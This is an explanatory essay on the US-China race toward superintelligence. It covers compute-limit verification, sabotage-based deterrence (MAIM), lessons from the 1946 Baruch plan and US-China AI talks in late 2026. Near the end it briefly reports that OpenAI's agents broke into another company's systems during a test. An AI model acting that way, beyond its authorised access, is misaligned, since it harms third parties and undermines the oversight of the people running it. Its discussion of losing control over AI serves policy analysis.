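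Osgood's method is less useful if the rival is expansionist or if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Soviet leaders, for example, thought President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Osgood also counted on the nuclear deterrent to protect a country whose gesture went wrong. If a rival's AI might soon defeat that deterrent, even a small concession could be dangerous, so governments would have to start well before either side was close to having such an AI.

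### Checking limits on training

Larger steps would include limits on how much computation a developer may use to train one system. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could check compliance with such limits. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records detailed enough for inspectors to confirm that a permitted training run had produced those fingerprints. Inspectors would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

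Rough arithmetic shows why this could work at first. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take about 79,000 chip-years. A company with a million chips could finish it in a month, but a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years.

The method gets weaker as programmers find more efficient techniques. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the hidden site could match the old run in about one year. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually watch ordinary machines. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware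 in the long run. This kind of verification can enforce a ban for a time, but probably not permanently.

A limit on training also misses some of the danger, because AI agents that write code and run experiments could speed up research without any single training run exceeding the limit. Inspectors might therefore want to know what a data centre's chips are doing even when they aren't training a model, which companies and intelligence agencies would resist.

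American chip controls are a further complication. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors who track only American companies' chips will miss a growing share of the hardware, and Beijing will have to let them into its own factories.

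### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on deterrence rather than verification by inspectors. They hope the prospect of sabotage will deter any power from bidding for dominance, and they call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly exists and that governments should make it more stable.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument into three claims, using China as the saboteur for simplicity. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. It must then be willing to attack the American program severely enough to delay it by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks the first claim is about 70 percent likely, and the second and third about 60 percent each if the earlier ones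 hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development in this way.

Critics have attacked every step of the argument. The United States could expand its computing power so gradually that China never had an obvious moment to act. It could also move training underground or spread it over many sites. China might fear the response to an attack, or hope to copy whatever the Americans built. Delaney answers the first objection by arguing that a threat can deter without a clear line. Russia doesn't know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. He adds that advanced computing is concentrated in a few places that are difficult to fortify quickly, and that China could benefit merely by claiming to have planted malicious code in an American model.

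Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They find it much easier to imagine if the rival's systems were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A country that threatens sabotage also can't wait for an attack before acting, as it could if it were threatening to answer a nuclear strike. It has to act on an uncertain estimate of what a laboratory is about to achieve, and a false alarm could start the war that everyone wanted to avoid.

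The proposal does little to restrain emergency claims and depends on them. Delaney's first claim is almost the same as the first two premises of the Chinese emergency argument. If Chinese leaders do not believe that claim, they have no reason to attack, and the United States has no attack to fear. Delaney lists policies that would suit people who favor this kind of deterrence. One is to increase China's concern about the risks of a race to superintelligence. Another is to leave American data centres short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what is happening inside and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

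The threat of sabotage might restrain the race. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American laboratories would probably also accept limits on its own laboratories in return for an American slowdown. The two governments would then need verification to keep either from secretly racing ahead. They would reach an agreement much like the one reassurance is meant to produce, but after a period in which each had reason to attack the other.

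Delaney also considers a way to make China less afraid. The United States could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or to build a successor without the same rule. Ordinary promises lose their force once a country is too strong for anyone to hold it to them, but this rule might still hold. Beijing would have to be convinced that the rule worked and that the Americans could not remove it, and engineers can't currently guarantee either.

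### One emergency for both countries

Loss of control over AI is a danger to both governments. If both treated it as the main emergency, neither would need to blame the other for it, and an American warning could reassure Beijing. In 1946, politicians and scientists tried to treat the atomic bomb as a shared danger of this kind.

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. It reasoned that inspectors could not reliably police rival national programs. But if no country could lawfully own such a plant, the discovery of one would be a clear warning. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14. He told his audience that they were there to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Lewis-Jones,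 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).

Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards, and he would not give up the veto. On July 1 the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December, Baruch's plan won ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council.

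Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet territory would have been open to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they could know what Stalin was building. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. Stalin's crash program to build a bomb was already ten months old. Both leaders could call the bomb a danger to everyone and still treat the other's bomb as more urgent.

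In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall, who wrote the paper on an AI race with two others, asks why governments never treated nuclear weapons as a common threat. Macrosecuritization means presenting something as a threat to all humanity, whereas ordinary securitization usually concerns one nation. He gives two reasons in a forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

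People disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons while it was still possible to act. Many scientists and politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the threat, countries had built armed forces and alliances around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

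The other reason is that most people believe nuclear weapons prevent major wars, though a war would be much worse if deterrence ever failed. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 percent a year. The risk is about 4 percent over a president's four-year term, but 63 percent over a century. Today's leaders and voters get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant or felt they could do nothing about it.

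Rendall cautiously suggests that AI may follow the same path. Many researchers expect the danger to end once we learn to align superintelligence with human aims. If so, it would differ from the danger of nuclear war, which remains as long as the weapons exist. But alignment may be long and messy, and a system that is safe today may not stay safe. Rendall borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence. Companies climb a ladder in the dark and earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

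Lewis-Jones argues that humanity is already in an emergency because of nuclear war, and that the existing international order has failed to deal with it. He suggests that the great powers restore relations through a common security arrangement. But an earlier attempt failed for lack of trust, so it is hard to see how the arrangement could come before trust.

People can also turn a shared danger into a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then spend part of it on making superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that Washington would spend the lead on safety. A Chinese official could make the same argument as Aschenbrenner, and both governments would then be racing to protect humanity from the same danger.

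In one respect, an agreement on AI is easier to reach than one on the bomb was. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb, so it and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the United States and China could both stop short of it without either having to give it up.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The strongest recent call for joint restraint came from a company. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match this commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the Indian news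 agency ANI reported. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

Amodei's call is notable because he had earlier wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. It is also a modest form of reassurance in Osgood's sense, since Anthropic took the first step without waiting for a reply. But an American company chose the evaluators, so Beijing can check little, and none of the companies that answered was Chinese.

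The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about systems that far exceed human abilities.

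In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods is the sort of small step Osgood recommended, and it could give inspectors a common vocabulary if the governments agreed on limits.

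Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which described Xi's message more broadly as a call to cooperate in preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. In Lima two years earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions, but nobody has defined a major operation or said how either side would check the other's compliance.

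Competition continued alongside the talks. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay at the frontier as the best defence against them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and, at the same press conference, repeated that whoever wins the technology wins. Trump also said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

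Alexandr Wang, who had helped write the sabotage proposal, was now chief AI officer at Meta, which had just declined to support a general slowdown. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, he published an essay warning that people might not keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path".

The incident channel bears more directly on emergency claims than anything else the governments announced, because it could let one side explain an alarming event before the other side's analysts do. It would need people on duty with the authority to answer and a shared idea of what to report. Public statements had provided neither as of November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging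 Face, during a test. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a similar break-in or only about an attack that reached China.

A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine calls about minor incidents would build that habit and require very little of either government.
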